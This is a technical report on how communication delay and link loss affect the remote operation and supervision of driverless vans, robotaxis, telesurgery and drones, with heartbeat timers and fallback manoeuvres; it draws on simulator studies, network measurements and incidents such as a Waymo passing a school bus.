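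In the best-known driving experiment, published in 2019, Neumeier and colleagues had 28 licensed drivers weave between pylons, follow a winding road and park in a simulator. They added round-trip delays of 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds to the simulator's own 67. As the delay increased, average speed on the pylon course fell from 20.1 to 17.9 and then 14.9 km/h, and drivers left their lane significantly more often at the longest delay. Their median score for overall workload rose from 4.5 to 7.5 and then 13. The delays made no significant difference to parking. The researchers conclude that a round trip below 300 milliseconds is sufficient for trained operators, although even that delay affected steering and speed around the pylons.

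People often quote this experiment as showing that driving gets worse at 300 milliseconds, without mentioning that the figure is one-way. A designer who reads it as a round-trip figure will set the limit at half the delay at which the drivers struggled most. A designer who applies it to each direction will allow twice the round-trip delay that Neumeier recommends.

Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, tested more delays, seven in all, from 0 to 900 milliseconds. Twenty people each drove a simulated double lane change five times at each delay, for 700 runs. The simulator delayed only the driver's commands, so the figures represent the whole added round trip. Drivers followed the course about as well at 300 milliseconds as with no delay. Their error was 1.6 times as large at 500 milliseconds and 3.7 times as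 large at 900, and they hit more cones. They also drove faster at the longest delays, which Lim and colleagues interpret as putting arrival ahead of safety. The small rise in error at 400 milliseconds was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows a gradual change somewhere between 300 and 500 milliseconds, not a sharp boundary.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive past roadworks, pedestrians and other obstacles in a simulator that already had a round-trip delay of 413 milliseconds, with another 100 or 300 milliseconds added. With the longer delay and a reasonably clear picture, their average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case. This doesn't show that people tolerate much longer delays than Lim found, because even the best case was beyond the point at which Lim's drivers started to do worse. The longer delay also brought more steering corrections and a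 higher heart rate. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. Average speed is therefore a poor measure of whether a delay is safe.

These experiments support a round-trip delay of about 300 milliseconds, excluding human reaction time, as a reasonable starting point for direct control at modest speeds. It is not a safety limit, because the drivers were in simulators, most were not trained remote operators, and hitting a cone had no consequences. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested a real car, measured 202 milliseconds from camera to screen alone, and judged remote driving safe only below 20 km/h.

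### Surgery over long distances

Surgeons now operate remotely over much longer distances, with much shorter delays. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial, in which 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals were to have robotic prostate or kidney operations. The surgeon was either in the same hospital or 1,000 to 2,800 km away. All 32 remote operations that went ahead succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. Staff postponed the other because equipment had crushed a cable. The trial ruled out, with high probability, a fall of more than 10 percentage points in the success rate, but 72 patients are too few to detect rare accidents.

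The average round trip over the network took 20 to 48 milliseconds because the hospitals used dedicated lines. They also had a backup line, and a local surgeon with a second console could take over at once. The trial therefore shows that surgery over a long distance can have short delays, but it doesn't show that a surgeon can cope with the delays of an ordinary mobile connection. Wireless surgery is at an earlier stage. *Feasibility of robotic telesurgery over wired and private 5 G networks*, by Artifon, Otoch and colleagues, reports longer and more variable delays on a private 5G network than on wired connections, though participants still completed their simulated tasks.

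A driverless van has no equivalent of the surgeon standing by in the room, so its designers have to provide the local backup in software. They can copy the dedicated line only partly, by paying for priority on a mobile network.

### What the robotaxi companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey asked all seven companies for their average and worst-case latencies. The table gives the one-way figures from his office's report.

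| Company | Average (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 to staff, 80 back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora | Withheld | Withheld |
| Tesla | Withheld | Withheld |

Senator Markey's office argued that each company had in effect chosen its own safety threshold, since there is no federal standard and no research has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. It cited the 2019 driving experiment as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and warned that an assistant on a slow link could give outdated advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that Markey had asked the federal road safety regulator to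 investigate.

The companies' main defence is that their staff advise the cars and do not steer them. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on advice based on an outdated picture if it conflicted with what the car could detect. The defence is sound for a car waiting behind an obstacle. The delay limits for steering do not apply there, and if a person needs several seconds to answer, an extra 100 milliseconds from an overseas centre makes little difference.

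It is weaker when the advice describes something that moves. An assistant who confirms that a lane is clear is describing the lane as it was when the car sent the picture. If the whole exchange takes three seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time. The relevant delay is the picture's age when the car acts, which includes the assistant's thinking time. None of the figures in the table includes that thinking time. A car could discard any answer based on a picture older than a set limit.

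Tesla's silence is the most serious gap because its staff may drive a car remotely at up to 16 km/h, so the research on steering applies directly to them. At that speed, a car with the Luxembourg prototype's loop delay would travel 2.2 metres before responding, in addition to the distance it covered while the operator reacted.

### A prompt answer that was wrong

The school bus incident that the senator's office cited happened in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The driverless Waymo car had stopped for the bus, which was loading children on the other side of the road. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and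 the car drove past while the arms were still extended. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The senator's office asked whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not yet give a cause, but a faster link probably would not have prevented the agent's wrong answer. The car was stationary, the agent was in the United States, and the arms were still out when the car moved off.

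The car had already done the safe thing before it asked, and its question let one person undo that. Waiting longer would have done little harm. For a question like this, a designer could use some of the available time to get a second opinion, or require the car to see the stop arms fold away before it moves. If each answer takes an illustrative 10 seconds, asking two people in turn takes 20 seconds, which is acceptable for a car that can wait a minute.

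### Choosing the kind of control

As delay grows, the remote person should make fewer and larger decisions, and the machine should handle more of the movement between them. Shared control and waypoints fall between direct control, which is remote driving, and advice. In shared control, the person steers and brakes, but onboard software corrects or limits their commands, for example to keep the van in its lane. With waypoints, the person marks places for the van to drive through, and its software chooses the steering and speed.

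The table gives a rough rule for a road vehicle. The experiments above suggest the first two boundaries, while the third is a judgement.

| Round-trip delay, excluding human reaction | Most direct control to allow | What the machine must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 seconds | Direct control at modest speed | Emergency braking |
| 0.3 to 0.7 seconds | Shared control | Keep its lane and avoid obstacles |
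| 0.7 to 5 seconds | Waypoints | Steer and set its speed between points |
| Over 5 seconds | Advice or a new goal | All movement |

The delay in the first column should be one that the link rarely exceeds. If the van's loop averages 250 milliseconds but reaches 450 one time in a hundred, the van belongs in the second row. A machine whose errors grow quickly, such as the unstabilised drone, may need to move further down the table. Designers can always choose a less direct kind of control than the delay permits. Advice is often the better choice even on a fast link, because a van that loses its adviser can still drive itself. An order to stop is useful at any delay, as long as nobody relies on it to prevent a collision half a second away.

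Each step down also requires more capable onboard software. A van in a construction site it was not designed for may be unable to drive safely between waypoints, even if waypoint control suits the delay. It must then either use direct control at very low speed, stopping between movements, or stay out.

Driving more slowly can compensate for some delay. Neumeier describes an algorithm that recommends a lower speed as latency rises, taking account of braking distance, the vehicle ahead and bends in the road. With the 2-second total delay in its budget, the van can stop within 25 metres at up to 34 km/h. To stop within 10 metres, it must drive no faster than 15.6 km/h, which is close to Tesla's limit for remote driving.

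Predictive displays are another way to keep a person in direct control. They use the machine's speed and the operator's recent commands to estimate where the machine is now, then shift or redraw the delayed picture to match. At 50 km/h, a picture that is 200 milliseconds old shows the road from 2.8 metres behind the vehicle's current position, and software can correct most of that error. Lim and colleagues say this work, which includes machine learning that predicts the next camera image, has extended the range of delays at which people can operate a vehicle remotely.

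A predictive display can shift the image of the road to the right place, but it cannot show a child who stepped out after the camera took the picture. It can extend the path of a cyclist who is already in view, but will be wrong if the cyclist brakes. It also needs an accurate figure for the delay, which is hard to obtain when the delay keeps changing. Correcting the picture does not get the operator's command to the van any sooner. A designer can therefore use a predictive display to make steering smoother, but should set the van's speed and onboard braking as if it had no such display.

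## Measuring the link and deciding when it is lost

A delay budget covers only the messages that arrive. A designer also needs to know how often the link fails to deliver messages in time, how long each failure lasts, and how long the machine should wait before it treats the link as lost.

### Four measures from aviation

Aviation regulators measure a control link by its transactions. A transaction is a complete exchange, such as an order to stop and the machine's confirmation. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025), which covers lower-risk drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, borrows four measures from an international group of aviation authorities:

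- Transaction time is the longest an exchange may take before whoever started it should switch to another procedure.
- Availability is the probability that an exchange can start when someone needs it.
- Continuity is the probability that an exchange finishes within the transaction time, given that the link was available at the start.
- Integrity is the probability that a completed exchange contains an undetected error, so a lower figure is better.

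An order to stop gets through in time only if the link is available and then holds. If availability is 99.9 per cent and continuity is 99 per cent, for example, the chance of this is 98.9 per cent.

Suppliers may calculate availability differently. An older ICAO definition divides the time a system works by the time its provider planned for it to work, so a network that shuts down every night for planned maintenance could have 100 per cent availability.

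Even an accurate availability figure of 99.9 per cent does not measure how long each gap lasts. Over a ten-hour day, the delivery van's link may be down for 36 seconds in total. That could mean 36 gaps of one second, or one gap of 36 seconds, in which the van would travel 500 metres at 50 km/h.

Whether many short gaps are worse than one long one depends on what the van uses the link for. If a remote driver needs one minute to take it past an obstacle, any gap matters. The chance that one begins during that minute is about 6 per cent with 36 short gaps a day and 0.2 per cent with a single long one. If the van only needs advice and can wait ten seconds for it, only the long gap matters. A specification should therefore state how many gaps of each length to expect, as well as the percentage.

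Some drone companies doubt that they can promise such figures. The Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link Policy Concept* (2026) summarises twelve consultation responses. One respondent argued that nobody can know in advance how a mobile network will perform along a flight path, and that the link need not guarantee any set performance if the whole system can cope when it fails. That is reasonable, but showing that a system copes still requires knowing how long the failures last. Respondents also doubted that short test flights could prove long-term performance. At 99.9 per cent availability, an hour's flight would have 3.6 seconds of outage on average, and many flights would have none.

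### Gaps in the field

Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen (2025), in *Towards Reliable Connectivity*, compared two Danish 5G operators with the Starlink and OneWeb satellite networks. Over three days, they drove two vehicles together around Copenhagen at up to 50 km/h, sending a packet every 2 milliseconds in each direction and collecting about 7.7 million samples. The table gives the percentage of packets that arrived within 500 milliseconds, first to the vehicle and then from it.

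| Network | City | Suburb | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G operator A | 99.999 / 99.994 | 99.999 / 99.999 | 99.999 / 95.75 |
| 5G operator B | 99.999 / 99.999 | 99.999 / 99.999 | 99.93 / 73.31 |
| Starlink | 88.24 / 84.83 | 96.24 / 96.59 | 50.65 / 50.88 |
| OneWeb | 81.00 / 78.37 | 97.56 / 97.79 | 43.47 / 39.12 |

The 5G figures for the city and suburb look excellent against a limit of half a second, but that limit is generous for remote driving. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (2026) cites an industry requirement that 99 per cent of the data from a remotely driven vehicle should arrive within 100 milliseconds. Operator A met this requirement only in the suburb (99.96 per cent, against 92.92 in the city), and operator B met it only in the city (99.86 per cent, against 97.22 in the suburb).

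The satellite links failed mainly when buildings or trees blocked the view of the sky. In the city, most interruptions happened when the vehicles turned at junctions. During one right-angle turn, the OneWeb link was lost for more than 20 seconds and the Starlink link dropped out at intervals of about a second.

Zhao, Baude and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching*, drove about 500 km in the American Midwest with a Starlink terminal on the roof. They logged 490 seconds of outages in five hours, an availability of 97.3 per cent. The terminal spent 45 per cent of the outage time searching for a satellite. A bridge caused one outage of about a second, and dense trees caused one of 1.28 seconds. But after the bridge, the terminal switched to another satellite and received data at about half the previous rate until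 the next scheduled switch. Those switches come every 15 seconds, so a link can return and still not be good enough for video.

The best data on gap lengths come from two stationary Starlink terminals. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations*, recorded 3,755 outages in three months of 2023. About 87 per cent lasted less than 2 seconds, 2.7 per cent lasted more than 5 seconds, and the longest lasted 31 seconds. Outages were much more frequent at the busiest hours for internet use. Both terminals had an almost clear view of the sky, and Starlink has added many satellites since, so the data are a better guide to the general pattern of many short outages and a few long ones than to how frequent or long outages are now.

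Mobile networks also have gaps, many of them when a vehicle or drone passes from one mast to the next. *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?* (2026) examined these handovers on drones using commercial 5G and found that 16.9 per cent led to an outage of at least a second, with a median of about 2.2 seconds, although the network had recorded the handovers as successful. Several handovers close together can be worse. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), the network delay for each video frame rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds during a drive of about 7.5 minutes, and such delays could last more than 30 seconds. A private network may not solve the problem. *ReDrone5G* (2026) found that one gave a drone lower average latency than a public network, but that the timing of its control messages varied more.

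### Using two links at once

A second link helps if its failures have different causes. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues calculated from their recordings what would have happened if each vehicle had sent every packet over two networks and kept whichever copy arrived first. In the city, combining Starlink with OneWeb reduced outages to about 2 per cent. In the forest, the pair still failed 40 per cent of the time, because the same trees blocked both.

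How the machine combines its links also affects when data arrives. Baltaci, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs*, flew a drone near Munich with three links: a direct air-to-ground radio network, private 5G, and a satellite. Their software split one stream of data among the links, resent lost data, and released everything in its original order. The drone stayed connected throughout, but data sent over a fast link often had to wait for earlier data on a slow one. The receiver got almost nothing for a while and then a burst of up to 35 megabits per second, although the drone produced a steady 10.

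Baltaci and colleagues distinguish connectivity continuity, which requires at least one working link at every moment, from service continuity, which requires every piece of data to arrive before a set age. A remote operator needs service continuity. Short messages such as heartbeats and stop orders use little bandwidth, so a designer can send them over every link and have the receiver act on the first copy to arrive. The backup link should also stay connected, because the satellite terminal near Munich needed a few minutes to reconnect.

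### How many heartbeats to miss

Suppose the centre sends the van ten heartbeats a second, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going missing regardless of what happened to the others. The van declares the link lost after k misses in a row. If N is the number of heartbeats an hour and p the chance of losing each one, then

false alarms per hour = N × pᵏ × (1 − p).

The last factor ensures that each run of misses counts only once. Here N is 36,000 and p is 0.05.

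| Misses in a row | Time | False alarms | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 seconds | 4.3 an hour | 4.2 metres |
| 4 | 0.4 seconds | One in 4.7 hours | 5.6 metres |
| 5 | 0.5 seconds | One in 94 hours | 6.9 metres |

Requiring one more miss makes false alarms 20 times rarer, but the van travels another 1.4 metres before it reacts. Five misses look like a good choice for a single van, although a fleet of 1,000 would still have about 11 false alarms an hour.

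These figures are too optimistic, because real losses come in bursts. A bridge, a building or a faulty handover interrupts the signal for much longer than a tenth of a second, so after one missed heartbeat the next is more likely to be missed. If the van loses the same 5 per cent of heartbeats in one-second gaps, three a minute, each gap removes about ten heartbeats in a row. The van then declares the link lost 180 times an hour, whether the threshold is three misses or five.

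Waiting longer also helps less than the formula implies. If losses were independent, waiting for five misses instead of three would make false alarms 400 times rarer. But of the 3,755 Starlink outages that Fang and colleagues recorded, a 2-second timer would have reacted to about 476 and a 5-second timer to about 103, a reduction of less than a factor of five.

### Fitting the timer to the danger

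The longest acceptable timer depends on how soon the machine becomes dangerous without its link. Suppose a remote driver is moving the van past roadworks at 10 km/h with 3 metres clear ahead. At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, the van needs about 0.6 metres to stop, which leaves 0.9 seconds to detect the loss and start braking. A half-second timer fits within that limit, but a 2-second timer does not, even though it would prevent more false alarms. With the half-second timer, the van will stop at every handover gap like those on the drones. If that happens too often, the operator can improve the link, choose another route or stop using remote driving there.

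The same van can drive itself along a mapped street for much longer without contact. It might therefore use two timers, one that ends remote driving after half a second without contact and another that declares the link for general supervision lost after ten seconds.

### When to trust the link again

A link at the edge of coverage may return for a second and fail again. If the van treats the link as lost after five missed heartbeats and as recovered at the next one it receives, a link that alternates between one second off and one second on will make the van change state 20 times in 20 seconds. It might repeatedly start to pull over and then resume driving.

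Separate thresholds for loss and recovery, which engineers call hysteresis, prevent this. The van could declare a loss after five misses but a recovery only when at least 45 of the last 50 heartbeats have arrived. With the alternating link, the van would then declare one loss, and one recovery after the link had settled. Requiring 50 heartbeats in a row would be too strict, since if 5 per cent were lost independently, the van would wait 24 seconds on average for such a run. In aviation, a remote pilot must also act before normal operation resumes.

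The van should also check how old each heartbeat is. If software holds messages back and releases them together, as it did near Munich, 50 stale heartbeats can arrive at once and make it look as if the link has recovered. Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority rules require aircraft control links to time-stamp their messages. The van could ignore any heartbeat more than half a second old.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority considers TCP/IP, the standard internet software that detects damaged data and resends it, sufficient for integrity on lower-risk drone flights. But resending takes time, so a link can meet its integrity target and still miss its target for transaction time. A couple of respondents noted that simpler protocols, which do not wait for lost data, might sometimes be preferable.

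### When only one side can hear

In the forest outside Copenhagen, Operator B delivered 99.93 per cent of packets to the vehicle within half a second, but only 73.31 per cent from it. A base station can transmit with more power than a vehicle's modem, and the test sent 5 megabits per second each way, which was probably close to the most the vehicle could send there. Heartbeats need far less capacity and might have got through more often, so a van's heartbeats could arrive normally at the centre while its video arrived too late to use.

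If the centre loses the van's pictures but its commands still reach the van, the staff can still order it to stop. Losing the command link while live pictures keep arriving is more dangerous for a machine that depends on an override, because the staff cannot stop the van and nothing on the screen shows them that.

Each side can detect a failure in either direction if every heartbeat carries a new number and the last number its sender received. If the centre keeps repeating an old number, the van's messages are not arriving. If the van receives nothing, it can report this to the centre, because its outgoing link may still work. The repeated number also lets the van measure the round-trip time with its own clock. Sierra Leone's rules require monitoring in both the aircraft and the pilot station, with alerts when either stops sending or receiving. The monitor must also alert the pilot if it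 fails.

### What a heartbeat proves

A heartbeat shows only that the equipment or software producing it is working. A heartbeat from a server at the centre will continue after an operator's screen has frozen or the operator has left the desk, and a reply from the van's modem will continue after the driving software has crashed. The network recorded the drone handovers as successful, which is a real case of a status signal not detecting the failure that mattered.

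The heartbeat should therefore come from the function that safety depends on. On the van, that is the software that would carry out a stop order. At the centre, a remote driver's workstation could send heartbeats only while the picture on the screen is up to date, the stop control works and the driver is holding down a pedal. Even then, the driver may be looking elsewhere. An occasional prompt that the driver must answer gives better evidence of attention, but only at the moment the driver answers.

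With remote assistance, usually nobody is watching the van between requests, so it has to rely on its time limit for receiving an answer.

### Timers from half a second to months

A useful timer is longer than the silences that occur in normal operation and shorter than the time it takes for silence to become dangerous. Both limits vary widely between machines.

PX4, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, by default treats the link to a pilot's hand controller as lost after half a second without a signal, and the data link to a ground station as lost after ten seconds. A pilot with a hand controller may be steering the drone directly, whereas a drone linked to a ground station is often following a stored route.

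Larger uncrewed aircraft can wait longer before treating the link as lost. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes a 2020 paper for an ICAO panel that set the limit at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere. Away from airports, air traffic controllers can usually predict where an aircraft will go if it continues on its planned route. Near an airport, controllers often give pilots new headings, so they need to know sooner that an aircraft can no longer follow instructions.

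In the European Train Control System, a train that receives its instructions by radio checks the age of the latest valid message. Each railway sets the maximum age and decides whether the train brakes when the message is older than that. The train has permission to travel only to a fixed point, and its onboard computer will stop it there if no new message arrives. A railway can therefore tolerate a longer silence than a remote driver could.

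Spacecraft often carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft tries alternatives, such as another receiver, in case its own equipment or settings are at fault. These timers commonly run for days, because controllers may have no reason to send anything for that long and a spacecraft coasting through empty space is in little danger. A short timer would cause needless and possibly risky equipment changes.

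In July 2023, NASA's controllers accidentally sent Voyager 2 commands that turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, and they lost contact. The spacecraft was due to reset its orientation on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake. The reset was part of a stored schedule, so it would turn the antenna back towards Earth even if Voyager 2 received no further commands, just as a countdown from the last command would. In early August, controllers used a powerful transmitter in Australia to send a correction, then waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked. Had the correction failed, the main loss from waiting until October would have been scientific data.

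## Choosing what the machine does when contact is lost

When the timer runs out, the machine has to act without further help. It can continue, hold its position, return, divert to another place, land, stop, or end the flight, which means deliberately bringing an aircraft down. Its options depend on what it can still sense, how much energy it has and what is around it.

| Option | Onboard ability | Energy | Surroundings |
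|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Everything the planned route requires | Enough for the whole trip | A route that others expect |
| Hold | Staying in one place or flying a fixed pattern | Drains an aircraft's reserve | Clear space for the whole wait |
| Return | Navigation and obstacle avoidance | Enough for the way back | A way back that is still open |
| Divert | Choosing among stored sites | Enough for the farthest site it might choose | A site that is free |
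| Land | Finding clear ground or following a runway's signals | Little | A clear landing area |
| Stop | Braking, and awareness of traffic ahead and behind | Almost none | Room for others to get past |
| End the flight | A trigger that works when other systems have failed | None | Nobody underneath |

Many uncrewed aircraft are programmed to hover, return home or land by themselves when they lose contact, according to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for pilots. Returning home can be risky because it can take much more energy than the outward flight. Suppose a drone flies at 12 metres per second through the air, has a 20-minute battery and sets off with a 6-metre-per-second wind behind it. It travels at 18 metres per second on the way out and only 6 on the way back, so the return takes three times as long. The drone must turn round after 5 minutes, 5.4 km from home, and even then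 it lands with an empty battery. If it loses contact after 8 minutes, it can't get home and must land somewhere closer.

### A fallback for each situation

If the delivery van was driving itself, it can usually keep going until it reaches a good place to stop, but a van with a remote driver has fewer choices. The table lists a suggested fallback for each of five situations.

| The van's situation | Fallback | What it relies on |
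|---|---|---|
| Parked | Stay parked and start no new trip | Nothing |
| Driving itself in a side street | Pull in at the next legal space | Normal driving software |
| At a junction | Wait at the line, or clear the junction if already in it | Detection of crossing traffic |
| On a fast road at 50 km/h | Drive on to the next lay-by and slow down gently | Lane keeping and a map of stopping places |
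| In a construction zone beyond its abilities, with a remote driver | Stop within the space the driver has kept clear | Very low speed and onboard braking |

A van needs two possible responses to losing contact at the junction, because stopping halfway across would block traffic from several directions. At 20 km/h, it takes only 3.6 seconds to cover the last 20 metres.

On the fast road, the choice is between a short drive without supervision and a long wait in a traffic lane. If the lay-by is 400 metres ahead and the van slows to 30 km/h, it gets there in 48 seconds. If it stops in its lane and a recovery crew takes 20 minutes, with a vehicle arriving every 4 seconds, about 300 drivers have to avoid it. These figures are illustrative, but the comparison favours driving on unless the van's sensors or software have also failed.

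A van that can drive itself could also finish its delivery without contact, but nobody could correct a mistake in the meantime. A compromise is to let it continue for a limited time or distance and then pull over.

It helps to choose the fallback before the link fails. An autonomous van could always have a stopping place selected, and update it as it drives. Before a tunnel or a narrow bridge, it would check that it could reach the other side unaided, and wait if it could not.

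### The danger from behind

Stopping immediately seems the obvious fallback for a remotely driven car with no driving software of its own. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, examined how such a stop would affect a car behind. They picked out about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another in drone recordings of traffic on a straight urban road in Germany. For each moment, they simulated the front vehicle losing its connection and braking to a standstill.

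The front vehicle braked at 3.41 or 1.71 metres per second squared. The simulation used two models of the driver behind. In one, the driver braked at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared after a fixed reaction time. In the other, a standard model from traffic research, the driver adjusted braking to the gap. The table gives the percentage of starting moments that led to a collision, as a range across the two models.

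| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

American highway designers assume that drivers take 2.5 seconds to react, but that figure has to allow for slow drivers, so the upper rows are probably closer to how an attentive driver would perform. Even with stronger brakes, so that both vehicles slowed at 6.5 metres per second squared, and a one-second reaction time for the driver behind, 10 per cent of the starting moments in the gap-adjusting model still ended in a collision.

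Brettin and colleagues stress that these percentages are not real-world crash rates. Many of the starting moments come from the same pair of vehicles a fraction of a second apart. The simulation also leaves out automatic emergency braking in the car behind, how often links fail, and how often someone is following closely. The results do show that a collision can happen when nothing is unusual except the lost connection. The driver behind has no warning, since there is no red light or pedestrian to explain the stop.

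A calculation for the van shows why gentler braking helps. Both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, an illustrative figure, and then brakes at 3.41 metres per second squared.

| Van's braking (metres per second squared) | Van's stopping distance | Gap the car behind needs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13.8 metres | 35.3 metres |
| 3.41 | 28.3 metres | 20.8 metres |
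| 1.71 | 56.4 metres | 3.9 metres |

With the gentlest braking, the driver behind has time to react and then slow down faster than the van. But the van travels four times as far as it does with the hardest braking, and without a driver it may leave its lane or hit something ahead. No braking rate is best in every case, so even for a simple stop the van has to sense what is in front of it and behind it.

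Small chances also add up across a fleet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a remotely driven van loses its link once in 100 hours and stops, that another vehicle is close behind half the time, and that one in ten of those stops with a vehicle close behind causes a collision. That is one collision every 2,000 hours, so a fleet of 100 vans, each working ten hours a day, would have one every two days. This suggests that a company cannot rely on link losses being rare unless it has measured them.

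Researchers in Munich have proposed a partial solution called the free corridor. The remote driver sees the path the vehicle would follow while braking if the connection were lost, and must keep that path clear. This protects whatever is in front when contact ends, but not the car behind or a pedestrian who later steps out from behind a parked car. A long corridor is also hard to keep clear in town, and shortening it requires harder braking.

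Ordinary driver-assistance features cannot take over when a remotely driven car loses contact with its driver. Automatic emergency braking only reacts to an imminent collision, and lane-keeping systems that need supervision no longer have it. The German regulation on remote driving requires a separate function for reaching a minimal risk condition but, as Brettin and colleagues point out, does not specify what that function must be able to do. British guidance calls stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

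### Remote operation only where the van can stop unaided

The last row of the van's table is the hardest to get right because a remote driver has taken the van somewhere its own software may be unable to stop it safely, as in the earlier construction-site example.

In their 2026 paper, Brettin and colleagues argue that this use of remote operators faces a dilemma. The vehicle should not need a remote driver at a site within its software's operational design domain, but outside that domain it has no reliable backup when the link fails. They propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the link, using either the driving software or a separate system built for that purpose.

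For example, a vehicle's software might not be able to drive in rain. A remote driver could still operate the vehicle in rain if another onboard system could bring it to a suitable stop. If neither system could handle snow, remote operation would be ruled out in snow, however good the connection. The vehicle must detect that it is approaching such a limit while it can still stop safely, because a remote driver may cross the limit without noticing.

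Under the proposal, the designer would have to prove that the vehicle can stop safely on its own, not that the mobile network is reliable. A vehicle maker can design and test an onboard stopping system, but it cannot control the network. Safety would no longer depend on good coverage, though coverage would still matter for completing trips.

One objection is that the dilemma is oversimplified. A car's software may be able to drive past a broken-down lorry and to stop safely beside it, yet need a person to confirm that crossing a solid line is acceptable. In that case, the car needs help but can still stop safely without it. The dilemma applies fully when the software cannot understand the road layout or detect the workers in it.

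Cost is a more serious difficulty, because companies often use remote operators to avoid building a vehicle that can handle everything alone. Brettin and colleagues accept that a system able to reach a minimal risk condition unaided counts as highly automated driving, and that it must work in the places the main software was designed to avoid. Their paper presents a concept but does not test it.

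Low speed makes the task easier. At 10 km/h, with the half-second timer, the van travels about 2 metres between losing contact and stopping. Under the same assumptions as before, a car behind at the same speed needs a gap of less than 5 metres even if the van brakes hard, compared with 35 metres at 50 km/h, so the stopping system has to check only a short stretch of road. Driving slowly through a construction zone can therefore meet the proposed condition when driving at normal speed would not, provided that a stationary van would not block an escape route or a site entrance.

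The proposal also allows for exceptions that need further study, such as when a passenger is in immediate danger or when a vehicle is needed for a rescue during a natural disaster. In those cases, moving may be safer than staying in place, even if the vehicle has no dependable fallback.

### Stopped vehicles in the way

A vehicle can stop without hitting anything and still cause harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that stopped in bad places. In Austin, a car stalled in the road near a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance until first responders moved it by hand. During a 2024 storm there, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated stops in front of buses and trams.

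They explain that the minimal risk condition mainly accounts for the danger of the vehicle hitting something. It is based on the assumption that other people can adapt to a stationary obstacle. That assumption fails when a car stops at the entrance to a fire station. Elsewhere it can fail gradually, as a queue builds up behind a stopped car that did little harm in its first minute.

Pulling over is not always better than stopping. The list includes the case of a woman in San Francisco whom a human driver knocked into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in October 2023. Tandon and colleagues treat it as an example of a harmful sudden stop, but the robotaxi had already stopped when it tried to pull over and dragged her. It had misjudged the collision, and pulling over would have been sensible after a different one. A van that may have hit someone should stay where it is until a person has checked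 around it.

*When Stopping Fails* proposes "human-interactive autonomy" as a remedy. Vehicles would recognise police officers and road workers, understand gestures and spoken instructions, and communicate with the people around them. Remote staff would guide a vehicle out of situations it could not interpret.

When the supervision link is down, remote guidance is unavailable, but a police officer standing next to an autonomous van can still wave it forward. Simpler local controls, such as a way for firefighters to put the van in neutral or drive it out of the way, may help sooner. Any such control also raises the question of who may use it.

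The incidents come largely from news reports and public hearings, and there is no count of the stops that caused no trouble, so they cannot show how often stopping causes trouble. Tandon and colleagues do not test whether their remedy would have prevented the cases they list. Designers can still use the list to identify places where the van should avoid stopping: station entrances, tram tracks, ramps and the only lane past an emergency.

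### Why an aircraft's fallback must be predictable

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by predicting where each one will be in the next few minutes and giving instructions early enough to prevent conflicts. When a remotely piloted aircraft loses its link, the controller can no longer redirect it and must move other aircraft out of its way. To do that, the controller needs to know where the remotely piloted aircraft will go and when.

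When an uncrewed aircraft loses its control link, it changes its transponder code to 7400. It then usually stays on its current route for a set time, which gives controllers time to clear a path, before starting its lost-link route. That route may lead to another airport or a holding point.

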